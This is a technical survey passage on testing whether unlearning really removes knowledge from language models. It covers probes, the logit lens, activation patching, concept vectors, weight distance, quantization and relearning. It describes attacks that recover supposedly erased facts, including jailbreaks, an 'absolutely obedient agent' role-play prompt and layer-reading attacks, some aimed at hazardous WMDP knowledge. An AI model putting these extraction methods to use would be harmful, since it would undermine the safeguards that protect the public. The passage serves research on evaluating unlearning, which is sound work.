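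A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it in 2019 for probes that looked for grammar. The tester assigns each word, or here each author, a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe memorizing them. If a probe scored 85% on real genres and 80% on random ones, very little of its accuracy could be attributed to the hidden states. A probe can only guess the random labels of new authors, so the control is most useful when the same authors appear in both training and testing.

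Neither precaution stops a probe from using a cue that correlates with the fact. A probe might learn from some authors that certain kinds of surname go with certain birthplaces, and then correctly predict the birthplace of an author it has never seen. The surname is in the prompt, so the probe would do equally well on a reference model that was never taught the facts. Training an identical probe on such a model shows how much of the original probe's score comes from such cues.

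### Two studies with probes

The first broad attempt to examine the internals of an unlearned language model used one trained to forget Harry Potter. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced the details of J. K. Rowling's books. Their main score, based on GPT-4's grading of how much knowledge of the series the model's completions showed, fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) then ran eight tests on the model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated the prompts, tried jailbreaks, supplied background about the books, fine-tuned the model on excerpts, asked trivia questions, trained probes, compared the model with one they had only told to feign ignorance, and checked for damage to its knowledge of related subjects.

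For the probes, Lynch and colleagues used two-choice trivia from a set of 1,239 questions that GPT-4 had written. Each question had an easy version and a hard version, whose false answer was more plausible and closer to the world of the books. On easy questions, probes read the correct answer from the unlearned model as accurately as from the original. On hard questions, they were slightly but noticeably less accurate on the unlearned model. Both sets of probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers. Lynch and colleagues also trained probes without labels, by requiring the probabilities of two contradictory answers to add up to 1. These probes performed erratically from layer to layer, possibly because they had picked up some other feature that differs between the two answers.

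The probes did best on the easy questions, where success is the weakest evidence that the model still knows the books. If the false answer has little to do with Harry Potter, a probe can choose correctly by recognising which answer sounds like the books. The unlearned model did show some loss on the hard questions, which require more specific knowledge. The probes also added little to what plain questioning had already shown. On short-answer trivia, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the model continued stories more than what it could answer.

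Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found a much wider gap between outputs and probes, but in image classifiers. They used several unlearning methods to make networks that classify photographs forget whole categories. They then froze each network's features (the hidden state just before the final layer) and trained a new linear classifier on them, using data that included labelled pictures from the forgotten categories. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten category for networks made to forget one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

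| Model | Network's own answers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Never-taught reference | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% |

A probe recognised the category 77% of the time even in the reference network, which had never seen it, because features learned from other pictures also help to distinguish new ones. Every method therefore seems to have left more of the category in place when it is compared only with the original. In a similar experiment with the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the reference (85%) than on the original (75%). SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD thus left less for a probe to read than retraining without the category would have done. Only SalUn, random labels and UNSIR left more than the reference,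 and that excess could be leftover knowledge.

Gao and colleagues trace the gap to the final layer, where an image classifier has one weight vector per category and picks the category whose vector best fits the features. After unlearning, the forgotten category's vector no longer pointed towards the features of its own pictures. When they applied the random-label method to the final layer alone, which left the features unchanged, accuracy on the forgotten category was still 0%, and accuracy on the others was 93.4%. A language model has no separate output vector for each fact, so unlearning can't hide a fact by turning one vector away. The percentages don't carry over to language models, but tests on them still need a never-taught baseline.

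### Reading the middle layers with the model's own output layer

The logit lens avoids the danger that a probe will learn the fact, because it involves no training. The tester takes the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ from layer $\ell$ and applies the output layer as if the model had ended there:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}(W h^{(\ell)}).$$

This gives a probability for every token at every layer. A correct answer may become likely in the middle layers and then become unlikely again before the final layer.

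Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used this pattern to extract facts that they had tried to delete. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model, and selected several hundred facts it knew that had one-token answers. To delete each fact, they rewrote a weight matrix at one layer (ROME) or several (MEMIT) so that the model gave a dummy answer. An attack then collected up to 20 candidate answers and succeeded if the true one was among them. One attack took the most likely tokens at several layers, and another took the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between one layer and the next.

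With ROME, the better attack found the answer 38% of the time, and with MEMIT, on a different set of questions, the success rate reached 89%. Allowing 20 candidates makes sense if the attacker can check them, as with guesses at a password, but some of the successes may then be luck. In the paper's example, the deleted answer is "Spain", and a list of 20 likely countries would often include Spain even if the model had never learned the fact. When limited to one candidate, the attack was right 18% of the time, which is harder to attribute to guessing.

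The weakness of the logit lens is that it reads every layer with a matrix made for the last one. If unlearning rotates or distorts the hidden states in the middle of the model, the matrix may produce nonsense even though later layers could still use those states.

### Copying hidden states between models

Activation patching tests whether a model can use a hidden state, not just whether an outside observer can decode it. The tester runs a model on a prompt and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. In a second run, which can use a different prompt or model, the tester replaces the hidden state at the same point with the saved one, and the remaining layers compute the answer from it. If the answer changes, the saved state must have caused the change.

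Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied patching to unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B and, in other experiments, restored some of the original parameters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, added random noise to the part of a prompt that named the forgotten subject, measured the average change in the hidden states, and fed that change back into the model while it answered. On 35 questions about Harry Potter, this raised the unlearned model's ROUGE score from 0.57 to 0.65. Telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised it to 0.78, so access to the hidden states gave no advantage on this test.

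*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a more exact use of patching, called the Unlearning Depth Score. It needs the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model that was never taught the fact. The test runs all three on the same question and correct answer, and examines the tokens that contain the fact, such as "historical fiction".

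The tester begins by copying the reference's hidden states into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts those tokens. Let $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell$ be the average fall in the log-probability of the answer tokens when the copy is made at layer $\ell$. A large fall means that the original's hidden states at that layer carried something the reference lacks. The tester ignores layers where the fall is 0.05 or less, then repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. The score for one question is

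$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell\; r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \text{the ratio } \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell}\text{, limited to the range 0 to 1}.$$

The score is 1 if the original model can answer no better from the unlearned model's hidden states than from the reference model's, and 0 if it can answer as well from them as from its own.

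Lee, Kim and Jo examine one case in which a model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction". The table shows the results for some of the model's 16 layers (numbered from 0) and the same ratio computed from logit-lens readings.

| Layer | Fall with reference's states | Fall with unlearned model's states | Patching ratio | Logit-lens ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
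| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, patching the reference's hidden states into the original model cut the probability of an answer token by a factor of about 3.7, while patching in the unlearned model's cut it by a factor of only about 1.3. The original could still get most of the answer from the unlearned model's hidden states. The logit lens showed even less of the answer at that layer in the unlearned model than in the reference. Over all layers, the logit lens score was 0.801, which would suggest that most of the fact had gone, but the patching score was only 0.209.

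Lee, Kim and Jo compared tests on 60 small Llama models, 30 trained on data that included TOFU's largest forget set and 30 trained without it. The Unlearning Depth Score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, against 0.927 for the logit lens. The truth ratio, which uses only answer probabilities, scored 0.947, so a good output test detected knowledge better than the logit lens, one of the two main ways of reading hidden states.

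These figures come from a favourable setting, partly because neither group contains an unlearned model. The comparison therefore can't show how well each test detects suppressed knowledge, which is the difficult case. The Unlearning Depth Score also uses a never-taught model as its standard of complete erasure, which should help it recognise other never-taught models, but the logit-lens score had the same advantage and did worse. Reassuringly, the Unlearning Depth Score rose with the share of the forget set that a model had never been taught. At the smallest size, models that had missed 10%, 50% and 100% of the set scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, and the order was the same in models up to eight times as large.

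Patching relies on the original model's later layers to decode the unlearned model's hidden states, so it would count a fact as erased if the fact survived in a form those layers could not decode. Lee, Kim and Jo argue that the layers can realign a distorted vector, as apparently happened with "historical fiction". The layers are unlikely to undo an arbitrary rotation, however. The score's upper limit of 1 also hides over-unlearning, because a model whose hidden states have become meaningless scores the same as one that matches the reference.

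Ranking 150 unlearned models by $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$ alone, without the reference, gave almost the same order as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The reference is still needed to determine what value would count as complete erasure. All of these results are for TOFU and short factual answers, and even there an average can hide large differences between types of question. In a model that had learned to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 on average, while names, titles and other details scored below 0.05.

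### How far the hidden states have moved

Some tests ask only how much unlearning has changed the hidden states, without looking for a particular fact. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs two models on the same texts and puts their hidden states at one layer into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

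where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines CKA with measures based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. Its summary measure, the mean PCA distance, is how far the average hidden state has moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions, averaged over all layers.

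They call forgetting catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too, and reversible if a short course of further training restores performance on the forget set. After a single unlearning request to Yi-6B, an open language model, the measures barely changed and further training usually restored most of the lost performance. The more informative experiment applied gradient ascent for 100 requests in a row, at three learning rates (a learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights). Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

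| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy after retraining on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| High | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Low accuracy alone would not have shown which models could recover, because at the medium rate the model recovered completely even though it had nearly stopped predicting the text correctly. The PCA distance, measured before the retraining, does identify the model that could not recover. But that model's accuracy on the retain set also fell to about zero and stayed below 2% after retraining, and its hidden states had moved almost as far on retained text as on forgotten text. The distance therefore detected a generally broken model, which a few ordinary questions would also have revealed.

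Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, and Xu and colleagues found only a tentative example. They used a version of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on the retain set. Further training on retained text raised forget-set accuracy to only 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is necessary because the further training used none of the forgotten text, and in their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

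The example also shows that a distance means little by itself. The hidden states had moved by 11.8 on the forget set, almost exactly as far as in the medium-rate model that recovered completely, but the methods and the retraining text both differed. Xu and colleagues therefore claim that distance predicts recovery only when the amount and source of the retraining data stay fixed.

Lee, Kim and Jo used CKA to measure how closely a model resembled one that was never taught the information. It separated their two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.648. A model can rearrange its hidden states without losing a fact, and losing one fact among thousands may have little effect on their overall arrangement.

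### When the hidden states seem empty

A probe can miss information because it is too simple for the form in which the model stores it. For instance, a method called LEACE removes whatever linear probes can read about a property but can leave traces that a more complex probe would find. Reisizadeh and colleagues think something similar explains RMU's good results. Li and colleagues had checked RMU with linear probes that chose among the options of a multiple-choice question. A method can defeat such a probe just by disrupting the ranking of a few tokens at one position.

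Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a new output layer for each hidden layer, starting from a copy of the model's own, so that each new layer could produce full answers. They trained these layers on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. One test question from MUSE's news articles asks in what year a comedian hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but the output layer trained on hidden states from three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, they found substantial leakage, including from RMU models that had shown no leakage under linear probes.

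This kind of probe can find more than a linear probe, but it can also learn more from its own training data. An output layer for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters, and when trained on the forget set it learns the subject matter and style of the missing answers. It may also learn facts if questions about the same person or event appear in both the training and test sets. It therefore needs a baseline from a model that was never taught the material even more than a linear probe does.

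Deeb and Roger object to the whole approach because no probe, however powerful, can find a fact that doesn't enter the hidden states. Hidden states depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so knowledge in the weights that the prompt doesn't activate doesn't appear in them. Their example is again RMU, where probes score poorly, yet other researchers have got hazardous answers out of RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks. A prompt that doesn't trigger RMU's redirection towards one fixed vector may let the model compute its old hidden states.

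Jang and colleagues' results for RMU do not show which explanation is right, since neither their probes nor their reworded questions recovered anything. Their results for ELM fit Deeb and Roger's account better, because the Hindi filler made the probes more accurate without changing the weights. A tester who had probed only the plain questions would have underestimated what the model knew.

Patil and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of misleading result. They changed the ROME edit so that it also made the logit-lens probabilities in the middle layers as even as possible. The two logit-lens attacks then succeeded about 2% of the time, which alone would suggest that the model had forgotten the facts. But rephrased questions still drew out the deleted answer within 20 attempts in 28% of cases.

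## Tests that inspect the parameters

A test that reads the hidden states covers only the prompts the tester tried. The weights are the same whatever the prompt, so a tester who could read a fact directly from them wouldn't have to guess which question brings it out. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what they stand for.

### Concept vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, translate some of the parameters into words. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose output is a weighted sum of vectors:

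$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j.$$

The coefficients $m_j$ depend on the prompt, while the vectors $v_j$ are parameters. Each $v_j$ has the same dimension as a hidden state, so a tester can multiply it by the output layer's matrix, as the logit lens does with hidden states. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top-scoring tokens show what the vector promotes. For one vector in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

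The model has 352,256 of these vectors, and few give such a clear list. The study's 2024 version, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, describes how Hong and colleagues searched for the ones that do. They discarded 30% of the vectors in each layer using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and chose by hand from the highest-rated ones. They found 130 "concept vectors" in Llama and 245 in another open model, OLMo-7B.

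A suggestive list of words doesn't prove that the model uses the vector. To check, the researchers added random noise to one vector at a time, kept all other weights fixed, and asked the model about that concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept and had little effect on the others. This left 105 vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

The check is weaker than it sounds because, by the study's own figures, the noise was about five times as long as the vector it replaced. If a vector had a large coefficient on Harry Potter questions, replacing it would add a lot of noise on those questions, which might spoil the answers even if the original vector had contributed little. Setting the vector to zero would have been a cleaner test.

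Hong and colleagues then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept. The table shows some results for Llama. The overlap of top tokens is the number of tokens on both the old and new lists divided by the number on either. The last two columns give the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers before and after unlearning, where 1 would mean the answers had not changed. Needle is their own method, which damages the concept vector directly.

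| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Cosine similarity of vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| MEMIT (dummy answer) | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.207 | 0.565 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.588 | 0.678 |

An overlap of 0.988 between lists of 200 tokens means that about 199 tokens stayed on the list. Gradient difference and NPO therefore changed the model's answers a great deal but barely changed the concept vectors. Even a version of NPO that trained only the MLP matrices containing these vectors left the overlap at 0.983.

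Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. But the last column shows that answers about other concepts changed almost as much. In OLMo, gradient difference changed those answers more than it changed answers about the target concept (0.522 against 0.710, where lower means more change). Some of the apparent suppression may therefore be a general change in how the model answers questions.

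The coefficients are better evidence of suppression. On questions about ten concepts, the average coefficient of the concept vector was 2.50 in the original Llama and 1.42 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the model to prefer text about something else. Two handwritten jailbreaks raised the coefficient in the DPO-trained model to about 2.1. DPO therefore left the vector in place but reduced its activation, and the jailbreaks partly reversed that reduction. But the jailbreaks also raised the coefficient in the original model, so they don't specifically undo unlearning.

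### How far the weights have moved

A much simpler measurement needs no interpretation of individual parameters. It is the distance between the weights before unlearning, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, make the case for inspecting the parameters with experiments on image classifiers. These were small enough that they could also train a reference model without the data to be forgotten. In their main experiment, this forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not that picture was in its training data. The reference model classified just under half of the unusual ones correctly.

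Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about that of a reference model that had never seen them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned classifiers a little further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, while the reference model's accuracy did not change after the same training. Since the retain set contained none of the forgotten pictures and training on it did not help the reference model, the information must still have been in the unlearned weights. Few experiments with language models distinguish removal from suppression this clearly.

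The methods that failed had moved the weights least. Those that resisted somewhat better, such as fine-tuning on retained data with a penalty on large weights, had moved them further. Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u,$$

and measured accuracy along the way. Between the original and the never-taught reference, accuracy collapsed partway, which suggests that the two had settled into different solutions. Between the original and the SCRUB model it did not.

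Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to move the weights. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another rewards distance during training. Both resisted recovery much better than existing methods. A third method, which created a barrier between the two models but moved the weights less, did worse, so the researchers consider distance the more reliable sign. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

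Some evidence from language models supports this. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that changed the weights more than DPO and NPO did and was more robust to relearning. But this comparison covers only three methods, which differ in many ways besides how far they move the weights.

How far the weights move can't by itself measure removal. Reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match moves the weights a long way but leaves every output the same. A small edit in the right place might destroy a fact. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related objection and proposes a measure of where the changes fall. That measure's forecasts of recovery belong with the other predictors. Adding noise to every weight probably works because the noise damages everything and the repair uses only retained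 data, so the procedure roughly imitates retraining from scratch.

### Rounding the weights

Small changes to the weights have another consequence. Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With $N$ bits per weight, the spacing is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the representable values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. If unlearning has moved a weight from 5 to 8, both values round to 0 and the edit is lost. With 8 bits, the representable values are about 1.6 apart, so 5 and 8 round to different values and the edit survives.

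*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen to a whole model. On average across methods that try to protect the retain set, unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose before 4-bit rounding and 83% after it. The table gives the paper's scores for verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books in MUSE. "KL" marks a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original's.

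| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never-taught reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding adds no information about the books, and it barely changed the reference model's score, so the recovered text must have been in the unlearned weights. The model trained by gradient ascent with a retain loss scored only slightly above the reference after rounding, so it shows much less sign of leftover knowledge than the other three.

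Zhang and colleagues blamed the small learning rates that developers use to protect a model's other abilities. They instead applied a larger learning rate to only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. After 4-bit rounding, NPO with a retain loss then scored 0.0 instead of 66.0. But with gradient ascent and a retain loss, the same change cut the score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, from 6.7 to 0.0, even before rounding.

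Two replies from late 2026 offer different explanations. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, attribute the failure to the shape of the forget loss. If $g$ is the gradient of a loss at the unlearned weights and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ to the weights alters the loss by roughly

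$$g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

A small change to the weights can undo the forgetting where the loss curvature $H$ is large. One paper plotted the loss for a single model and found that the forget loss curved much more sharply than the retain loss. It then simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and trained only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. On MUSE's news articles, these changes lowered NPO's verbatim score after 4-bit rounding from 33.2 to 21.8, close to the 18.5 scored by a reference model that was never taught the articles.

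Yuan and Yuan (2026) found a more mundane cause in the training code in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. Much of this code stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose numbers lie further apart the larger they are. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers differ by about 0.00012. An unlearning step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the computer rounds the weight back to its previous value, and the next step starts from there. Near 0.003, the gap is only 0.000015, so the same step is large enough to change the weight.

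About 83% of the weights never changed in the code that Zhang and colleagues used. Almost all the weights that did change were smaller than 0.004, and coarse 4-bit formats round weights that small to zero or close to it.

Yuan and Yuan tested this explanation by switching to stochastic rounding during unlearning and changing nothing else. Under this rule, if a weight's possible values are 0.00012 apart, a step of 0.00001 moves it to the next value about one time in twelve, so small steps add up correctly on average. With this change, NPO on MUSE's news articles moved 92% of the weights instead of 17%, and the verbatim score after one kind of 4-bit rounding fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

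Both models had forgotten too much by then, which could have made recovery harder. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison with models from earlier in the unlearning. These models had verbatim scores of 9.1 and 10.8 before compression. Compression raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with stochastic rounding.

This is stronger evidence than a plot of the loss, because the unlearning objective stayed the same. But stochastic rounding also made the overall change to the weights larger, so it doesn't isolate the effect of which weights changed. Yuan and Yuan isolated that effect in a model with one billion parameters by storing the weights at high precision and allowing unlearning to change only about 9% of them. When these were the weights nearest zero, 4-bit rounding raised the average probability of the forgotten answers by 26.2 percentage points.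 Rounding did not raise that probability when unlearning changed the same number of randomly chosen or large weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a similar restriction reproduced only part of the recovery, so the size of the changes matters too.

Recovery through rounding is thus more a fault of particular training set-ups than a general property of unlearning. Yuan and Yuan saw no severe recovery on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and little verbatim recovery on MUSE's news articles under some finer-grained kinds of 4-bit rounding. Later unlearning methods often withstand rounding too. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the verbatim score on the news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after 4-bit rounding, still well below the reference's 20.1. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery on either MUSE or WMDP.

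A model may still contain the knowledge even if rounding its weights doesn't reveal it. Siddiqui and colleagues rounded their image classifiers too, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures didn't return at any precision at which the classifiers still worked. This was true even of the classifiers that regained almost all of that accuracy after a little training on retained data.

### Networks whose weights can be read

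In a small enough network, a tester can see the stored knowledge directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, a study listed at the ICLR 2026 conference, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas of the form

$$(a\wedge b\wedge c\wedge d)\vee(e\wedge f\wedge g\wedge h)\vee\dots$$

The network receives a list of true and false values and should answer yes if all the variables in at least one clause (a bracketed group in a formula) are true. Each clause stands for a fact. Some neurons in the trained network have large positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause, and others suppress false positives. Anyone who knows the formula can find its clauses in the weights.

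Kodama and colleagues made networks forget one clause, adjusting each method until the network missed that clause every time but still recognised the others. Besides gradient ascent, they used task vectors, which meant training a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracting the resulting change from the original weights. They also used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the original on data without the clause. They then retrained the networks and counted a clause as recovered if the network recognised it at least 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data. The table gives two distances, one for the neurons that detect clauses and one for those that suppress false alarms. Each distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the clause's weights before and after unlearning, so 0 means no change in direction and 1 means no resemblance.

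| Method | Distance | Recovered by training on other clauses | Recovered by training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 and 0.002 | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 0.004 and 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1.013 and 0.989 | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent made the network fail on the clause every time but left the pattern that encodes it almost unchanged. Training on unrelated clauses then often restored the clause. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained on retained pictures. The distilled networks never recovered the clause from training on unrelated clauses, though they could learn it when trained on it alone. Their large distance from the original network would not have proved removal by itself, because a distilled network could store the same clause in different neurons.

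Kodama and colleagues also asked why unrelated training helps recover the clause. The weights might drift at random out of the narrow region in which the clause stays hidden, or the training might specifically reverse the edit. They measured what fraction of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the original edit. It averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables. The fraction doesn't distinguish moving back along that line from moving further out, but a reversal is much more likely because the clause returned. This is plausibly because the neurons serve several clauses, so repairing the others restores the shared weights.

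### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression in full-sized language models. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning each single number that a layer computes, contributes to the correct answer $y$:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's value, and the derivative is the rate at which the answer's probability changes as $h_i$ increases. A neuron with value 2 and derivative 0.05 contributes +0.1, and the same value with a derivative of −0.05 contributes −0.1. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. If it hid the fact, the positive contributions should remain, and new negative ones should cancel them.

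Yang and colleagues applied common unlearning methods to facts about celebrities in Llama-3.2-3B. For most methods, negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". These neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so the model may have kept the facts but lost the connection to them.

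The measurement itself could produce some of this pattern. The derivative of a probability contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure of the answer and 0.21 when it is 30% sure. A model that had only become less certain, by this amount, would show positive and negative contributions about four times as large. Yang and colleagues did find that positive contributions also grew after gradient difference, which they interpret as neurons competing.

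They also retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on others. They counted only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so accuracy began at 0%, but guessing afresh among the three options would give 33%. After retraining, Llama reached 68% when it had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 48% with gradient difference, which suggests that much of the knowledge had survived. Retraining Llama on ordinary instructions instead raised its accuracy to at most 33%, no better than guessing. For another model, Qwen-2.5, retraining on ordinary instructions after gradient ascent raised accuracy to 64%.

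Yang and colleagues then added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages new negative contributions. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions, Llama scored 15% with the penalty and 48% without it. The penalty also removed a trace that plain gradient difference had left in the later layers. Logit-lens readings of those layers had ranked the true answer above a false one only about 20% of the time, well below chance. With the penalty, the rate was close to 50%.

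### Obstacles in large models

Kodama and colleagues could interpret their networks because they had written the formulas and knew which inputs belonged to each clause. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of a language model. Its neurons may each respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept may be spread over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that few studies examine how unlearning works inside a model because knowledge is so hard to trace there.

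Concept vectors get round this problem only where a model keeps a concept in one place. Finding 105 usable vectors in Llama required GPT-4 to rate nearly 250,000 lists of tokens, and a different model needs a new search. The search also covers only the MLP layers, although attention layers may store facts too. After Needle destroyed a concept vector, the model's answers about the concept still had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.588 with its original answers, probably because other parameters also held information about the concept. A damaged vector therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, though an intact one is a reason to suspect that it remains.

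The readings are also too coarse for many purposes. The list with "Herm" and "wand" shows that a vector concerns Harry Potter, but not whether the model still encodes who Harry's best friends are. A developer worried about one dangerous laboratory protocol would learn little from a vector for virology, which the model also needs to answer harmless questions.

The contributions that Yang and colleagues measure are specific to individual facts, but the tester can compute them only for chosen prompts, so, like hidden states, they can miss what other prompts would reveal. Weight distance needs no prompts and is easy to compute for a model of any size, but it gives one number for the whole edit, so it cannot show which facts the edit affected.

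## Tests that measure how fast the knowledge returns

A tester can also train the unlearned model a little further and watch its answers. The tester doesn't need to know where a fact is stored in the weights or find a prompt that brings it out. If unlearning has only suppressed the fact, a few training steps may restore it.

### The relearning curve

The tester chooses some training data, fine-tunes the unlearned model on them, and measures its performance on the forget set after each step. If $A(t)$ is the accuracy after $t$ steps and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, the relearning time is

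$$t^* = \min\{t : A(t)\ge\tau\}.$$

Testers interested in sample efficiency count the training examples needed to recover the knowledge, which shows how much of the forgotten material someone must already have. Counting training steps instead measures how much computing the recovery takes.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, measured relearning time in image classifiers. They made networks forget either a whole category or 100 pictures from one category, then retrained them on the forgotten pictures and counted how many passes through the data it took for the loss to fall to a fixed value. On CIFAR-10, networks unlearned by gradient ascent misclassified practically every picture in the forgotten category, as did a reference network that had never seen that category. But when retrained, the unlearned networks quickly returned to perfect performance,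 while the reference network took longer.

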